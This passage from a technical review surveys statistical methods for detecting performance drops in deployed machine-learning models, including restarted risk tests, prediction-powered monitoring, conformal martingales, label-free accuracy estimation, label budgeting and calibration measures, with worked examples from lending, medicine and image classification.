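Restarting the test turns it into changepoint detection, which looks for when the risk rose. The version that Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starts a new test at every time step, keeps the earlier ones running, and raises an alarm when any of them does. A test that began close to when the risk rose includes few of the good cases from before the change.

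Starting new tests all the time weakens the guarantee, because the probability of a false alarm at some point is no longer limited to δ. The usual measure is the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when no harmful shift has occurred. If each test has a false alarm rate of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. With a δ of 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 time steps, which is 20 days if a new test starts each day or 20 cases if one starts with every case.

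The other measure is the average detection delay, usually for a change that occurs at the least favourable moment. In the worked example, lowering δ_T from 2.5% to 0.01% gives a longer run length but raises the number of cases required under the fixed-sample bound from about 1,200 to 2,900. That is still far fewer than 20,000, and it doesn't depend on how long the model worked well beforehand.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied a restarted monitor to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so a model can underestimate the number of early repayments while still ranking borrowers correctly. Xu separates errors in the number of repayments from errors in which loans are repaid by taking each month's number as given and testing only the latter. The monitor tracks the calibration slope,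 which measures how strongly the outcomes follow the model's scores.

Each month, Xu's monitor starts a new confidence sequence for the slope. It raises an alarm when the ranges from different starting months no longer share a value. Setting δ to 5% guarantees an average time to a false alarm of at least 20 months. In simulations with a constant slope of 0.759, the monitor raised false alarms in at most about 4% of runs over 116 months, so false alarms were rarer than the guarantee allows.

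On real loans from January 2016 onwards, the monitor signalled in April 2018 that the slope of a model frozen in 2015 had fallen. In August 2019, it signalled that the slope of a model retrained every January had risen. A separate test of whether the slope had dropped below a tolerated minimum of 0.646 raised no alarm for either model. The frozen model's slope was about 0.76 over the whole period, so its fall was detectable but within the tolerance.

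Xu also examined why the retrained model's AUC varied from month to month. Simulations that kept the slope fixed but used the actual loans and numbers of repayments reproduced 78% of the variance in 2004–2015 and 70% in the later period. The intervals around these estimates are wide (57–100% and 48–100%), but much of the monthly variation in AUC apparently did not come from changes in the slope.

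A similar problem affects error rates in general. If a model misses a larger share of sick patients than the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, its error rate rises when the disease becomes more common, even if both shares stay the same. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) therefore proposes monitoring recall (the share of positive cases the model catches) and specificity (the share of negative cases it clears). Neither changes under pure label shift, where only the proportion of positive cases changes. In tests on simulated streams and four real datasets, the paper's detector raised no extra alarms under label shift, unlike detectors that follow the error rate. Label shift may still be harmful, but the remedy may be a different threshold instead of a new model.

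### Prediction-powered monitoring

All these tests become slow when labels are scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by also using unlabelled cases. A second model supplies synthetic labels for these cases, and a few true labels correct the resulting bias.

At each time step, the monitor receives n labelled cases (x_i, y_i) and N unlabelled cases x̃_j. Let ỹ be the synthetic label for a case. The estimate of the risk is

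R̂ = η × average of L(f(x̃_j), ỹ_j) over the unlabelled cases
 + average of [L(f(x_i), y_i) − η × L(f(x_i), ỹ_i)] over the labelled cases,

where η sets how much weight the synthetic labels receive. Suppose that η is 1 and that the deployed model disagrees with the synthetic labels on 12% of the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, it disagrees with the synthetic labels 10% of the time but with the true labels 14% of the time. The synthetic labels understate the error by 4 points there, so the estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%.

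The corrected estimate equals the true risk on average, however bad the synthetic labels are. If S is the expected loss measured against synthetic labels and R is the true risk, the expected value of the estimate is ηS + R − ηS = R. The ηS terms cancel because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. This requires no assumption about the labelling model, but the monitor must choose η using only earlier data. The monitor then applies the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of guarantee.

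A bad labelling model can still make detection slower. The best value of η is

η* = Cov(u, ũ) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(ũ)],

where u is the loss against the true label and ũ the loss against the synthetic one. If the two are unrelated, η* is zero and the monitor should ignore the synthetic labels. Synthetic labels also widen the range of possible estimates from 0–1 to between −η and 1 + η, which loosens the bound. They speed up detection only if they reduce the variance by enough to make up for this.

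Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. They allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, which is high for practical use.

- For image classification, they gradually added noise to small photographs. The running risk crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no labels from the deployment raised no alarm during the experiment. When the deployed model supplied its own synthetic labels, in a version that measured squared loss, the alarms came at about 760 and 790.
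- For language models, they monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered benchmark questions, and introduced harder questions from step 200. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without. Better labelling models helped. With an adaptive η, the average alarm time fell from 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model to 450 with GPT-4.1.
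- For telecommunications, they simulated a base station with 16 antennas and a neural network that decodes the incoming signal. Each block of data contained one symbol that the receiver already knew, which served as a label, and 32 that it did not. As the direction of the signal drifted, prediction-powered monitoring again raised the alarm earlier on average, with the decoder supplying its own synthetic labels.

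These gains are modest. The delay after the risk crossed the limit fell by about 20% for the images with an external labelling model, and by 12% for the language model in the main comparison. With GPT-4.1 it fell by about a third. Much stronger labelling models are now available and could reduce the delay further. However, the deterioration in this experiment was unusually sharp because the hard questions were ones that another model had already failed to answer.

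The method needs some true labels at every time step. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version for labels that arrive only at intervals. This version fills the gaps with a method for monitoring without any labels, so it again relies on assumptions about how well a substitute measure tracks the errors.

### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tests whether the labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so it can detect changes that don't increase the risk. It first scores how strange each case is, for example by the distance between the model's prediction and the correct value. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

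*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets against that even spread by multiplying the monitor's wealth after each case by 1 + e(p − 0.5), where e is −1, 0 or 1. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6, so a run of unusually strange cases makes it grow. While the data remain exchangeable, the wealth is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value.

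This test can raise an alarm when a shift is harmless or even beneficial. Prinster and colleagues took a model that predicts medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th test case. The model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm after the change, even though the intervals contained the true value more often than before.

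Their weighted version adapts to changes in the inputs. A classifier learns to tell new cases from old ones, and the monitor uses it to estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become. If patients over 80 are now twice as common, the scores of earlier patients over 80 count double in the p-value. The monitor then tests the hypothesis that P(Y|X) hasn't changed and the estimated weights are right. In the medical spending experiment, the weighted martingale raised no alarm.

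A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to compensate. If only the weighted martingale does, concept shift is more likely. If only the input martingale does, the model can probably stay in use.

Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly concept shifts were detected by their method and by tests from Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracked how often the true value fell outside the interval. The table gives the average detection delay, measured in number of cases.

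| Method | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted martingale, single test | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Risk monitoring, single test | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| Weighted martingale, restarted | 102 | 156 | 143 |
| Risk monitoring, restarted | 111 | 154 | 193 |

The single tests had a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and the restarted ones were set to an average run length of 20,000. Without restarts, martingales were more than three times as fast as risk monitoring, but most of that advantage disappeared with restarts. The running average probably explains a good part of the difference. Risk monitoring also had its tolerance set to zero, so the comparison does not test its main benefit, that an operator can specify how large an increase matters.

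Podkopaev and Ramdas had earlier tried standard martingales on simulated label shifts. Slow drifts produced similar curves whether they were harmful or benign. The martingales also missed shifts that occurred before monitoring began, because the deployed cases were all alike. Prinster and colleagues avoid this second problem by starting from labelled cases collected before deployment.

Early versions of the paper omitted a condition that the theory behind the weighted version needs: a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the omission while reviewing the theory with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and published a counterexample with three observations. The condition holds for the hypothesis they tested, so the experimental results remain valid.

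Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, object to conformal monitoring in hospitals because hospital records are rarely exchangeable. Patients at the same site or on the same treatment resemble each other, and practice changes over time. They prefer tests that compare performance before and after deployment with a stated tolerance. Their proposal has a similar weakness because it assumes that cases within each period are independent. The standard tests they list also compare two fixed samples, so an operator who repeats them has to correct for the repetition.

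### Late labels

When labels arrive late, their delay adds to the time the test needs. If the monitor in the worked example needs 60 days' worth of labels and each label takes 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes about 90 days after the shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the wait in credit and fraud decisions as a blind period, during which managers have only indirect evidence of how a model is performing. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates an extreme case, a mental health classifier monitored by a detector that reacts when precision drops by more than 5%. The detector raised an alarm soon after the deterioration began when labels were instant, but raised none within the simulation when labels took months or years, as is realistic for mental health outcomes.

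Late labels alone don't invalidate an always-valid test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves this for a betting monitor that processes labels in the order they arrive and fixes its stake before seeing each batch. The proof requires the delay to be unrelated to the outcome, which is often untrue. A hospital may learn on day 3 that a patient has been readmitted, but it can't confirm until day 30 that a patient has not been readmitted within 30 days. If a monitor used each label as soon as it arrived, readmissions would be overrepresented at first. Waiting 30 days for every patient removes this bias but lengthens the delay.

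Operators can also use a substitute that is available sooner than the label. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes, laboratory results and 30-day readmissions in place of 90-day ones, but warn that these can be noisy and become less accurate over time. Prati and de Faria instead count each pending case according to the model's class probabilities until its label arrives. The bias of this interim estimate depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are. On real data, the method recovered the true recall in some settings, but only partly corrected precision and specificity.

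### Selectively observed labels

Some cases never get a label, and the model's predictions may determine which ones. A lender that follows its model learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected applicants would have, so it can't count the good loans it refused. In medicine, a test result can determine whether a patient has the biopsy that would confirm it. Staff may also consult a model only for difficult cases, which makes its measured error rate higher than it would be across all patients.

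More labels of the same kind don't solve this, because a confidence sequence will converge on the error rate of the labelled cases, not of all cases. Prediction-powered monitoring also fails, because its correction assumes that the labelled cases are representative of the rest. The most direct solution is to obtain labels for a random sample, for example by approving a small share of applicants at random, but that can be expensive and in medicine may be unethical.

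### Labels altered by the model

A model can also change the outcome it predicts. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors often arrange a follow-up appointment for patients with a high score. Suppose that 40 out of 100 flagged patients would have returned without an appointment, and that appointments prevent half of these returns. The hospital sees 20 readmissions, and the model's precision appears to have dropped from 40% to 20% because doctors acted on its predictions. If they later began to ignore the model, its precision would seem to recover.

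Feng and colleagues compared several monitors based on a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. With a required precision of 40%, the chart adds 0.4 for each flagged patient who doesn't return and subtracts 0.6 for each who does. It takes the largest total over all possible starting times, much like a restarted test, and raises an alarm when that total exceeds a limit. A naive version uses the observed outcomes without adjustment.

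One corrected version weights each outcome by the inverse of the patient's chance of receiving the treatment they got. A patient who had a 20% chance of receiving no appointment, and received none, counts as five patients. The operator knows these chances if the hospital assigns appointments partly at random. Otherwise the operator has to estimate them, assuming that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. The method also requires every patient to have had some chance of each treatment, which is less likely the more accurate the model is.

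Another version needs no weights and checks whether the predicted risks, given the treatment each patient received, are too extreme for any group of patients. Its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean either that the model has deteriorated or that it was never well calibrated for a small group.

In simulations with a shift after 500 patients, the naive chart detected the shift fastest when everyone was affected, partly because precision had already dropped when the model went into use, but it was among the slowest in other settings. The check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful of the corrected versions. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the shift affected patients with appointments, who were otherwise less common, and slowed it when the shift affected those without.

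*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that an operator can ignore the effect of treatment if the monitor tracks performance for patients with given characteristics, and either the records explain the choice of treatment or any bias in that choice stays constant over time. The result also assumes that outcomes are known immediately, but a hospital has to wait up to 30 days to find out whether a patient has been readmitted.

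## Estimating failure when no correct answers are available

Some operators never receive labels, or receive them too late to act. They can still log the model's inputs and outputs, and several methods use these to estimate how many outputs are wrong. Each method relies on an assumption about how the world may change, because estimating errors without labels is impossible without one.

### A limit on all label-free monitoring

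Imagine two worlds in which a bank receives the same mix of loan applications, so P(X) is the same in both. In one, nothing has changed since the bank validated its model. In the other, the recession from the earlier example has changed P(Y|X). A monitor without labels has only the applications and the model's outputs, and the outputs depend only on the applications. Everything it can measure has the same distribution in both worlds, so any rule for raising an alarm behaves the same way:

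P(alarm | recession) = P(alarm | no change) = false alarm rate.

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% therefore has a 5% chance of detecting the recession, whatever its sample size.

The argument has three premises: the monitor receives nothing that depends on current labels, P(X) is the same in both worlds, and both worlds are possible. An early sign such as a missed first payment is a substitute label, so using it would break the first premise. To give a guarantee without labels, a method has to assume that some changes cannot happen, which denies the third premise.

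*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) extends the limit to cases where P(X) does change. It proves that even an operator who knows the source distribution and the new P(X) perfectly can determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if the operator's assumptions leave exactly one possible P(Y|X). Therefore, no single method can work for every kind of shift.

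The earlier flu example shows why. In it, 5% of patients have flu, and 90% of them have a fever, as do 10% of the other patients. A model that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever is wrong 10% of the time. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 14% to 26%. If the cause is label shift, flu has become more common (20% of patients) and the error rate is still 10%. If the cause is covariate shift, a feverish patient is as likely to have flu as before, and the error rate rises to 18%. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the covariate shift is harmful, but the records look the same in both cases until someone confirms the diagnoses.

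Methods make different assumptions about how the data can change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lists some that assume covariate shift and others that assume known label frequencies. Its own method assumes that only the labels and a few features shift together.

### Accuracy estimated from the model's confidence

If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so operators can estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose the bank's model gives 90% of applications a score of 95% and the other 10%, which are harder, a score of 60%. The average is 91.5%. If the harder applications grow to 40% of the total, the average falls to 81%, and so does the accuracy, provided the scores remain calibrated.

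An estimate based on the model's confidence would not detect a drop in accuracy caused by the recession. If the mix of applications stays the same but the model is now right on only 80% of those it scores at 95% confidence, its accuracy falls to 78% while its average confidence stays at 91.5%.

A variant called difference of confidence, which *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes, subtracts the drop in average confidence from the accuracy measured on source data. This corrects for a model that was always somewhat overconfident, but not for one that becomes more so after the shift. Garg and colleagues point out that neural networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a new domain. Their own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), doesn't use the scores as probabilities:

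1. On labelled source data that the model did not train on, the operator finds the threshold at which the share of cases with lower confidence equals the error rate. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases, the 100 least confident cases fall below the threshold.
2. On new data, the operator estimates the error rate as the share of cases below the same threshold. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

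ATC assumes that the number of cases below the threshold continues to match the number of errors, though they need not be the same cases. This assumption may fail even for a calibrated model. In the bank example, 8.5% of the source cases must fall below the threshold, which amounts to 85% of the harder applications. When harder applications grow to 40% of the total, 34% of all cases fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 66%, although the true figure is 81%.

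ATC nevertheless did well on real networks. Garg and colleagues tested it on image and language datasets with artificial corruptions, newly collected test sets and unfamiliar subpopulations, and its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. One possible reason is that networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data, so a method that exaggerates the drop in accuracy can end up closer to the truth. If so, ATC benefits from a pattern in these benchmarks that an operator can't confirm for a new shift without labels.

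More recent work also finds average confidence fragile. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compared it with a method that uses the class frequencies in the training data as its reference. The second method was less sensitive to shifts in the mix of classes that the detector predicted, and most of its estimates stayed within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. It would presumably be less accurate if the true class frequencies changed, because its reference would be out of date.

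*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that relying only on evidence from the monitored model weakens such methods, because that model's predictions become biased under shift. Its method therefore uses a separate foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Disagreement methods also use other models, but train them on the original task.

### Disagreement among models that fit the source data

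Source data often fit several models equally well. If those models give different answers on new cases, the source data did not settle what the right answers are, and the deployed model may be wrong. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron:

1. It collects a small batch of N unlabelled new cases, for example 20.
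2. It trains another classifier of the same type to fit the labelled source data and to contradict the deployed model on the new cases. Each contradiction has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so contradicting the whole batch is worth less than getting one more source case right.
3. It removes the cases on which the two models differ and trains another classifier on the rest, up to five times. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that any of these classifiers contradicted.
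4. It does the same with 100 batches of unseen source cases, and raises an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of them.

A second version compares how uncertain the group of classifiers is about each case, measured by the entropy of their average prediction.

A model trained on patients aged 20 to 60 might learn to recommend a treatment to everyone over 50. A rule that recommends it only between 50 and 65 fits the same data. If the hospital starts to admit patients in their seventies, the two rules give opposite recommendations for all of them, and the test raises an alarm. The alarm is correct if the treatment doesn't work at that age and false if it does. If the treatment instead stops working for patients in their fifties, both rules are wrong but still agree, so the test raises no alarm. Detectron rules out this last case by assuming that P(Y|X) is fixed.

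Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, offer D3M, a less demanding version that needs neither retraining nor access to the source data once the model is in use. The last layer of their network has a probability distribution instead of fixed values, and the deployed model uses the average prediction from that distribution. For each batch, D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the distribution and records the highest rate at which any of them contradicts the deployed model. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates for 1,000 batches of source cases.

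Both papers used three shifts known to reduce accuracy. A heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary was tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. A classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs was tested on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection built to resemble them. A model that finds cancer in lymph node tissue was tested on slides from a new hospital (the Camelyon17 data). The table shows the share of batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases that set off an alarm. It includes KS tests on class probabilities, the best method in *Failing Loudly*.

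| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 13%, 22%, 46% | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45%, 88%, 100% | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% |
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |

Detecting a failure from 10 or 20 unlabelled cases is impressive, since the tests on labelled errors needed hundreds. But these figures measure only how often the methods respond to harmful shifts, and the comparison with Detectron gives D3M an unfair advantage. D3M was allowed a false alarm rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron figures that Nguyen and colleagues quote match those that Ginsberg and colleagues published for a rate of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well those settings detected the same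 shifts, which an operator couldn't do in advance. Even so, D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease with 50 cases. With 200 cases, it detected at least 99% of the batches in all three datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes. They used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in the half-years that followed, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, among whom deaths were almost ten times as common, to the test data. D3M detected the resulting drop in performance, as did all the methods they compared it with.

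The theory behind D3M doesn't establish that a rise in disagreement means a rise in errors. One lemma is meant to show that, without concept shift, errors rise whenever disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's source error and κ limits how much the probability of any set of inputs can differ between source and target. But the inputs on which two fixed models disagree are such a set, so their probability can rise by at most κ, and no shift can satisfy the condition. The paper's limit on false alarms doesn't establish the link either, because it covers only shifts in which disagreement does not rise.

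A second theorem shows that the method can miss failures even with P(Y|X) fixed if the deployed model is poor. Alternative models that are equally accurate on source data can then already disagree with it often on that data. Disagreement on new data may be no higher, in which case the detection rate falls to roughly the false alarm rate.

### A second model that predicts errors

Instead of searching for disagreement, an operator can train a second model to predict where the first goes wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, feed such predictions into the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They don't need accurate predictions of each error, only a rough separation of large errors from small ones:

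1. They train an error predictor on labelled source data.
2. On further labelled data, they choose one cut-off for what counts as a large error and another for when the predictor flags a case. At most 20% of flagged cases may have small errors, and within that limit they catch as many large errors as possible.
3. In deployment, they track the share of flagged cases with a confidence sequence. They raise an alarm when the implied share of large errors clearly exceeds the source share plus a tolerance.

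If P₀ refers to the source data and P_t to the average over deployment so far, the third step uses

P_t(large error) ≥ P_t(flagged) − P_t(flagged, small error) ≥ P_t(flagged) − P₀(flagged, small error).

The last inequality is the assumption that wrongly flagged cases do not become a larger share of all cases. Suppose that 10 of every 100 source cases have large errors, and that the predictor flags 8 of those and 2 others. If it later flags 25 cases per 100, the assumption implies that at least 23 have large errors, and with enough data the monitor raises an alarm. If the 15 extra flagged cases actually have small errors, the assumption is wrong and the monitor has raised a false alarm. The monitor can also miss a failure. If large errors double to 20 per 100 because the model starts failing on a group it used to handle well, the predictor may still flag only 10 cases. The lower bound is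 then 8, so the monitor does not raise an alarm.

In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below 1 percentage point, so a modest tolerance would usually cover it. Operators can't check this themselves without labels.

In one experiment, a network classified photographs of celebrities but did badly on men with blond hair. The monitor detected an influx of such photographs nearly as soon as a version with access to the true errors. In a larger experiment on four tabular datasets, Amoukou and colleagues removed most of a group from the model's training data and gradually reintroduced it in deployment. The monitor caught 83% of the shifts that the same test detected with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. The original test, run directly on the predicted errors, caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were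 false. The setup favors the method because the data used to train the error predictor apparently still included the group, so the predictor could learn where the model was weak.

In a harder test using census data, models trained on 2014 data from one US state predicted incomes in other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the direct approach. It detected them an average of about 430 cases after they began, and 2% of its alarms were false.

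These results come from a more sensitive variant, which compares only the number of large errors that the predictor flags. That number can rise even when the total number of large errors does not. The stricter version, which tests the total, produced fewer false alarms but missed far more shifts.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their monitor with Detectron on health survey data. Detectron raised alarms in 66% of batches of 100 cases before any shift had occurred, whereas a calibrated test should do so in about 5%. Something in the setup probably did not suit Detectron, so the comparison is weak evidence about Detectron in general. In the largest batches, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false, while the error predictor caught 74% with 4% false.

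### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), Leest and colleagues estimate how a model is performing now by altering old, labelled data until they resemble the current data, running the model on them and counting the errors. They estimate what repairing a given fault would gain by running the same simulation without that fault.

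Changing the old data correctly requires knowing what changed. In their music streaming example, a fall in recorded listening may mean that people listen less or that a database join has failed. Importance weighting handles the first case by counting labelled records more heavily if their inputs have become more common. Optimal transport handles the second by pairing current records with similar labelled ones and borrowing their labels, on the assumption that only the recorded inputs have changed. Leest and colleagues measured how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

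| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for one cause and did worse than no adjustment for the other. Neither helped when both causes were present. Leest and colleagues therefore adjust for each cause in turn. They first reproduce each known fault on the labelled records, for example by deleting values at the current rate, restoring an out-of-date snapshot or applying a changed currency conversion. They then weight the records to match the current population, using only variables that the faults did not affect.

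Suppose age is now missing from 60% of records, and the model is right 90% of the time with age and 75% without it. Deleting age from 60% of the labelled records gives an estimated accuracy of 81%, before any adjustment for the population. The method detects the failure because the operator knows about the fault and can reproduce it in the labelled data.

The next table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when values were missing and the population had also changed.

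| Estimate | Twelve public datasets | Subscription cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Both sources combined | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The combined method was usually the best for other faults and measures too. One exception was the F1 score on loan defaults with missing values, where assuming no change was slightly more accurate.

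In a simulated 12-week deployment with five faults, the method also helped rank repairs. In week 6, a failed join affected many records but repairing it would have gained little, while a faulty payment mapping mattered most. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date table would have lowered the F1 score. But the method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. This deterioration also occurred without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause, but a change in P(Y|X) that the weighting variables don't capture would have this effect.

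The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the method had exact information about which ones had occurred. When four faults occurred at once, its estimates became less accurate as fewer of them were identified. A team that doesn't record failed joins or the age of its tables can't use most of the method.

### Spending a small budget of labels

With even a few labels, the first premise of the impossibility argument no longer holds. In the bank example, the recession reduces the model's accuracy from 91.5% to 78% without changing the applications. If the bank finds out the true outcome for 50 randomly chosen loans and raises an alarm at nine or more errors, it has an 80% chance of detecting the failure and a 2.4% chance of a false alarm. A label-free monitor with the same false alarm rate would detect the failure 2.4% of the time. Repeated checks need one of the sequential tests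 described earlier. The prediction-powered monitoring of Zhang and colleagues can reduce the number of labels needed.

Which cases to label depends on whether the operator wants to measure the error rate or find examples of failure. Measuring the error rate requires every case to have a known chance of selection. Labelling only the least confident cases, which contain more errors, would reveal none of the additional errors in this recession, because those are all among applications that the model scored at 95%.

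A better approach is to group cases by the model's confidence and label a random sample from each group. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) records the accuracy in each group and its standard deviation, which is largest where the model is right about half the time. A standard rule in survey statistics then allots labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation. For the bank, that means 40 of the 50 labels go to the confident group and 10 to the other. At the original accuracies, 39 labels allotted this way give as precise an estimate as 50 chosen at random from all cases. If the accuracies have since changed, the method may save fewer labels, but the estimate remains unbiased as long as each group is weighted by its current share of cases.

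An operator can find failures quickly by starting with cases on which other models disagree. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments on photographs, removing these cases raised accuracy on the rest, which suggests that the model had got many of them wrong. Rabanser and colleagues advise labeling the cases that look most unlike the old data, which serves the same purpose. Samples chosen in these ways will usually overstate the overall error rate. To correct for this, the operator can draw cases with known probabilities and weight each one by the inverse of its probability. Cases that look entirely normal also need some chance of selection, because a change in P(Y|X) alone may show up only in them.

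## Scoring the reliability of a single output

Users can't tell from a model's error rate which outputs to doubt, so developers compute a confidence score for each output. They do this in several ways, and distribution shift affects each one differently.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A calibrated score matches observed frequency, which a single output can't confirm, because it is simply right or wrong. Developers therefore sort labelled outputs into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

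ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs:

| Score | Outputs | Average score | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 88% | 8 points | 4.0 |

The ECE is 8 points, usually written as 0.08. The model is overconfident in the two upper bins and underconfident in the lowest one. Outputs in the top bin are wrong 12% of the time, three times as often as their scores imply.

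The ECE depends on how the outputs are binned. If all 1,000 outputs went into one bin, the average score would be 84%, the accuracy 78% and the ECE only 6 points, because the underconfidence would cancel some of the overconfidence. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) list this dependence on binning as a major limitation of ECE, along with its sensitivity to small test sets, in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*

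A low ECE also doesn't make a score useful. If the model gave every output a score of 78%, its ECE would be zero, but users couldn't tell good outputs from bad ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate good outputs from bad. In a simple version based only on whether each output was right, the constant score gets 0.172 and the scores in the table get about 0.168, where lower is better. The scores in the table do slightly better despite being miscalibrated because they separate better outputs from worse ones.

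### Unusual inputs, wrong outputs and better judges

People may take a low score to mean that the input is unusual, that the output is probably wrong, or that a person would do better. These can come apart. Consider an app that classifies photographs of skin lesions:

| Photograph | Is the input unusual? | Is the output likely to be wrong? | Would a dermatologist do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious mole, taken with a new type of camera | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
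| A lesion on the borderline between mole and melanoma | No | Quite possibly | Perhaps not without a biopsy |
| A face | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) gave face photographs to a skin lesion classifier, which labelled every one a vascular lesion. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% on its own test data to 74% on skin lesions from a different collection, though most of its outputs there were still right.

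*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much research on out-of-distribution inputs confuses the first two questions. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence, because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. A familiar kind of photograph can also get a low confidence score if it shows several objects, because more than one label fits.

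### Softmax probability and temperature scaling

The most common confidence score comes from the classifier itself. A neural network computes a number z_k, called a logit, for each possible label k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

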